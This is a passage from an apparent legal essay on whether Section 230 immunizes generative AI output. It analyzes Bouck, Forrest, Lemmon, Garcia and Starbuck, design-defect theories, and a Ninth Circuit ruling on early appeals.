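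This reasoning is a problem for Miers's best argument, because a company can still be a provider of whatever its model adds even when a user has the idea, asks for the content and intends the fraud. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one could read the ruling to mean that the statute does not cover anything new that a model generates, as opposed to what it copies from its sources or the user.

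Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think Meta should have been immune. They argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, so it is as neutral as a tool that suggests keywords. But a tool that suggests keywords leaves the advertiser to choose them, whereas Advantage+ Creative wrote whole sentences. The word "neutral" does not resolve the disagreement. Goldman has complained that the *Roommates.com* opinion used the phrase "neutral tools" five times and never defined it.

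On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a suit about similar scams. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs were investment advisers whose names and photographs scammers had used. They argued that Meta had helped develop the advertisements by using algorithms to show them to more people. Seeborg held that Meta was immune because the scammers alone had decided to fake the endorsements, and Meta's software had only spread the advertisements. Together, the rulings protect a company that distributes a fraudulent advertisement but not one that helps write it.

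### How far *Bouck* goes

Seeborg was deciding a motion to dismiss, so he had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Nobody had proved that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative for these advertisements, or which words it wrote if they did. The Reuters experiment showed only what the tool could do. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, reports that Seeborg let the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud proceed and dismissed those for breach of contract and discrimination.

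The surviving claims lasted less than three months, until the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case on June 11 in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). Baran and colleagues mistakenly place the case in California's Central District. A 1998 federal law bars large state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of nationally traded securities. The plaintiffs had escaped Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to make the false statements, and that allegation brought their claims within the 1998 law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so they can still try another kind of claim.

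The June order also exposes a weakness in the March ruling. In it, Seeborg explained that the plaintiffs would not have joined the WhatsApp groups without the apparent sponsorship of financial celebrities. If the scammers chose the celebrities and supplied the fake endorsements, as they did in *Suddeth*, Meta could argue that its software merely added sales talk to a fraud that was already complete. The plaintiffs would reply that the sales talk was fraudulent too. The case ended before anyone had to produce the evidence.

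That evidence may come from *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, an older case in the same district. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, sued Meta over advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency and other investments. A state court dismissed his complaint in 2022, largely because of Section 230. He amended it, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts allowed part of it to proceed. Forrest had alleged that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like and used generative AI to optimize them.

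Pitts conceded that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked. But he reasoned that Section 230 is a defense, so Meta could win at that stage only if the complaint showed that other people had provided all the unlawful content. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, Goldman thought this let a vague complaint through. He compared the case to *Goddard v. Google* (2009), in which Google kept its immunity although it had allegedly made suggestions to scam advertisers. *Bouck* is a stronger ruling on generated text because its plaintiffs identified a tool that writes sentences.

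In August 2026 the court in *Forrest* found that Meta was grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about how it had optimized the advertisements. The judge wrote that any reasonable social media company would have known that such data was central to its immunity defense. Where records of the finished advertisements are missing, the court will now assume that Meta used every optimization its system had created for them. This makes it harder for Meta to argue that its tools changed nothing, although Forrest still has to show that the changes contributed to the fraud.

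Trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts, and an appellate decision may take years. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's appeal in a case about harmful social media design. Companies that lose on Section 230 at an early stage will have to wait until the trial court has finished before they can appeal. Investors in two cases like *Bouck* have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026), but the judge had relied on the 1998 securities law to dismiss their claims.

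### Grok and Congress

Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could test the argument about prompts. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230. A user who requests such an image supplies the photograph and the idea, but the model makes the unlawful sexual image. On Seeborg's reasoning, xAI would be at least one of that image's providers.

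Much of the early litigation has been about where the cases should be heard. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI asked a federal judge in San José to halt a proposed class action while it sought a transfer to Texas. In July, a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of another woman's suit to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a judge declined to suspend a Minnesota law while xAI challenges it, so the state may fine companies that enable people to create nude AI images of real people.

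Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have expressly excluded generative AI from the immunity. Henderson and colleagues observe that the attempt to exclude AI suggests that existing law may protect it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Seeborg still applied the 1996 definition in *Bouck*.

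## Whether a product-design claim avoids Section 230

The outcome in *Bouck* depended on who had written the advertisements. A claim that a company designed a dangerous product may avoid Section 230 in another way, by not treating the company as a publisher. Brown's proposal is about design, so it might escape the immunity for this reason, regardless of who counts as the provider of a chatbot's words.

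### Snapchat's speed filter

On May 28, 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, one of the passengers had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a picture. Snapchat also gave users trophies without saying how to earn them, and many suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents of two of the men sued the app's maker, Snap, for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known of the danger from news articles, a petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit.

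The trial judge dismissed *Lemmon v. Snap* under Section 230, but a Ninth Circuit panel reversed the dismissal in a 2021 opinion by Judge Kim Wardlaw. She wrote that manufacturers have a duty not to design products that pose an unreasonable risk of injury, and that publishers generally have no similar duty. Snap could have met this duty without altering anything its users created. The claim also didn't rest on another person's information, since Snap itself had designed the filter and the rewards. The parents alleged that the danger was the speeding and that the post itself harmed nobody.

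Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, objected that the filter's sole purpose was to help users create content. He has a point, because removing the filter would change what users could send. But the danger arose while the driver was accelerating, whether or not anyone later sent a picture.

Wardlaw also limited the ruling by saying that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the young men other users' pictures of speeding, even if those pictures had encouraged them. She contrasted the case with earlier ones in which plaintiffs had used creative pleading to get around Section 230. In one, the plaintiff argued that the review site Yelp had turned a customer's defamatory review into its own content by adding a star rating and using the review in advertising. Claims like that failed because nobody could have been liable without the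 third party's content.

In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), labeling a claim "design defect" did not avoid Section 230. A girl's guardian sued Snap, Verizon and Apple in the Delaware Superior Court over material that a man had created and that had reached the girl. The court dismissed the claims against the companies. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* quotes the court's explanation that the man had created the content entirely by himself, and that the immunity applied whether the guardian called her claim negligence, failure to warn or design defect.

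### *Garcia* and the line between an app and its ideas

Sewell Setzer III was 14 in April 2023, when he began using Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after the chatbot asked him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she alleged had helped build the underlying model.

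In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had rejected a products liability claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged the app had distracted the driver. Conway concluded that Character A.I. was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

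Conway classed the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as ideas and expressions. She treated four other complaints as being about the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms such as saying "Uhm" and appearing to type. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

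Some of the four complaints are more separate from content than others. An app can check a user's age without reading any messages, but it cannot exclude indecent content without examining what the chatbot is about to say. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The criticism is fair for the complaint about indecent content, but it goes too far for the age check, which a court can evaluate without judging any particular sentence.

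Section 230 appears nowhere in the order. According to Conway, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the claim that Character A.I. is not a product. Goldman noticed that their First Amendment argument, as Conway presented it, was based on users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which avoided the question of who had created them. This may have been prudent, because a company that defends a chatbot's output as its own protected speech will find it harder to argue under Section 230 that the output came from somebody else.

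*Garcia* is therefore a ruling on what counts as a product and does not establish that design claims avoid the immunity. An appeals court is also unlikely to review Conway's distinction in that case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with parents who had brought similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

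### Why defamation is harder to recast

Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls an embezzler would have no injury without the false sentence, so they cannot argue, as the parents in *Lemmon* could about the picture, that it hurt nobody. Wardlaw herself called defamation "perhaps the most obvious example" of a claim that treats a company as a publisher. Under Conway's distinction, a false accusation also looks like an expression within the app. Brown's definition of a defect adds to the difficulty because it covers designs that make a model likely to generate defamatory statements, and applying it requires considering what the model's statements mean.

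The best reply is that courts ask where the defendant's duty comes from, not just how the plaintiff was hurt. A developer selects training data and tests its model before anybody asks the model about the plaintiff, when there is no statement to review, edit or withdraw as a publisher would. A duty to test carefully therefore looks more like a manufacturer's duty than a publisher's. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy makes the same comparison and suggests that an AI company may be acting unreasonably if it ignores the risk of libel altogether. It cites a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a particular kind of injury counted as evidence of a design defect.

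This reply works for testing and training, but not for every step a developer might take to prevent libel. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?* suggests that a plaintiff could also show negligence by proving that a company failed to monitor its program's outputs after release. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, however, Section 230 bars a claim if the alleged duty would require the defendant to monitor third-party content. Volokh's proposal that companies block a falsehood after a complaint has the same weakness, because removing statements is a publisher's job. If courts regarded a chatbot's output as third-party content, a plaintiff would have a stronger claim over inadequate testing than over inadequate monitoring.

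Even a claim about testing might fail if another person supplied the libel. Wardlaw's objection to creative pleading was that the claims ultimately depended on a third party's content, and a defamation claim always depends on what somebody said. Calling it a design claim would probably not avoid Section 230. Wardlaw's objection does not apply if nobody else supplied the libel.

### Is Brown's 2023 proposal consistent with her 2017 argument?

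In 2017 Brown thought that the families suing Twitter should not get around Section 230 by attacking the company for providing accounts rather than for the posts. In 2023 she proposed that people defamed by a chatbot sue over its design, which could seem like the kind of reframing she had rejected in the Twitter case.

The two positions are consistent if a language model's output is not another person's information. ISIS members wrote the posts on Twitter, whereas Brown's 2023 article starts from the premise that chatbots generate their own content. If her premise is right, a chatbot's maker has no Section 230 immunity even against an ordinary defamation claim, so the plaintiff does not need to call the chatbot a product. This is an inference from Brown's premises, and she does not state it in the introduction to her article.

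On this reading, the product label matters for fault, which a court can look for in how the company built and tested the model. Strict products liability dispenses with traditional fault, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, so a developer would be liable for any harm a defect causes. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, objects that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all the consequences of imposing it, and that it could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. His objection is much weaker against the version of Brown's proposal in which a court asks only whether the developer's design was reasonable.

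One of Brown's examples of a defect is a model trained on data full of falsehoods. Her two positions conflict when such a model accurately repeats a libel from that data. A plaintiff who sued over the choice of unreliable sources would be arguing much as the families did when they sued over Twitter's choice of users. By Brown's 2017 reasoning, the choice of sources would arguably belong to a publisher, and the suit should fail. She could answer that a developer does not display its training data the way Twitter displays posts, but that answer is weakest when the model has reproduced an accusation almost word for word.

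### Starbuck's suit against Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for ordinary defamation. He listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools had generated over the previous two months. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record, and took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and that an ex-wife, who does not exist, had accused him of abuse. Google does not contend that any of this was true.

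Starbuck had been complaining about earlier falsehoods since December 2023, when Google's chatbot was called Bard. According to his complaint, a Google employee who had tried to help him wrote in February 2024 that she had failed and had resigned. His two letters to Google in the summer of 2025 reached its legal department before the tools generated any of the 22 statements.

Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments on July 24 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage, Delaware requires only that a plaintiff's success be possible, not probable. The letters helped Starbuck on actual malice because the people responsible for the tools might have learned of the falsehoods from them and done nothing. Walters had not given OpenAI any such notice.

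Adams also accepted, for now, supposed admissions by Google's AI that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people who disagree politically with Google's executives. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of routinely getting the facts about him wrong. Adams said she could not reject the admissions before the parties had exchanged evidence. The letters are likely to matter more than the admissions, which are poor evidence because a chatbot can invent a statistic about itself as easily as it can invent a criminal record.

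Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable. She did not decide what effect Google's warnings to users should have, because nothing before her showed which warnings those users had seen. She also did not decide who at Google must have known that the statements were false.

Adams does not mention Section 230 in her opinion either. As she describes it, Google's motion challenged only the elements of defamation, and her ruling does not prevent Google from raising Section 230 later.

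Starbuck did not bring a products liability claim, but he used the design of Google's AI as part of his evidence of fault. Google combined Bard with its newer chatbot, Gemini, in 2024. Adams thought the two "may share a defamatory design", so Starbuck's complaints about Bard could be relevant to what Google knew about Gemini. This resembles Brown's idea of keeping the defamation claim and using design to decide whether the developer was at fault. But Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias into its AI, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

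### The cost of losing an early motion

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The ruling affects the cost of defending claims like these in federal courts in the western states, but it does not bind the Delaware court hearing Starbuck's case.

The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect adolescents. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found that many of the features the plaintiffs attacked were part of Meta's role as a publisher of other people's content. Section 230 barred some claims about those features, while other claims survived, so the plaintiffs' design-defect argument only partly succeeded. Meta appealed immediately.

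Parties in federal court can usually appeal only after a final judgment. A narrow exception covers some rulings that an appeals court could not effectively review later. A ruling denying immunity from suit can qualify, because a defendant who has gone through a trial has already lost that protection, but a ruling rejecting a defense to liability does not, because a court can still reverse the judgment afterwards. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held for the Ninth Circuit panel that Section 230 is only a defense to liability. Meta cited the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, but Nguyen read them as a rule about which law prevails. She noted that in other statutes Congress had expressly protected defendants from the burden of a trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

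Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, as the Delaware judge did in *Doe*, so a company with a clear defense will save as much money as before. The ruling hurts companies whose defense is uncertain, because if the judge denies the motion, they must pay for the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 protects them. They can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but Gonzalez Rogers had refused such a request from Meta over an earlier group of claims. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports that the appeals court also declined to pause the first trial, with jury selection due to begin two days later.

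The EFF, a digital rights group, called the result "absurd" and argued that it contradicts the statute's text and purpose. EPIC, a privacy group, explains the case for making parties wait to appeal. If they could appeal each ruling separately, they could prolong a lawsuit indefinitely and make it more expensive. Such a delay would hurt an individual plaintiff more than a company like Meta.

Chatbot makers are especially exposed to these costs. A restaurant review site can usually show from the complaint alone that a customer wrote the offending words. A chatbot maker may need evidence about the prompt, the retrieved documents or the training data to show that someone else supplied an accusation, and it may have to gather that evidence before a court will accept its defense.
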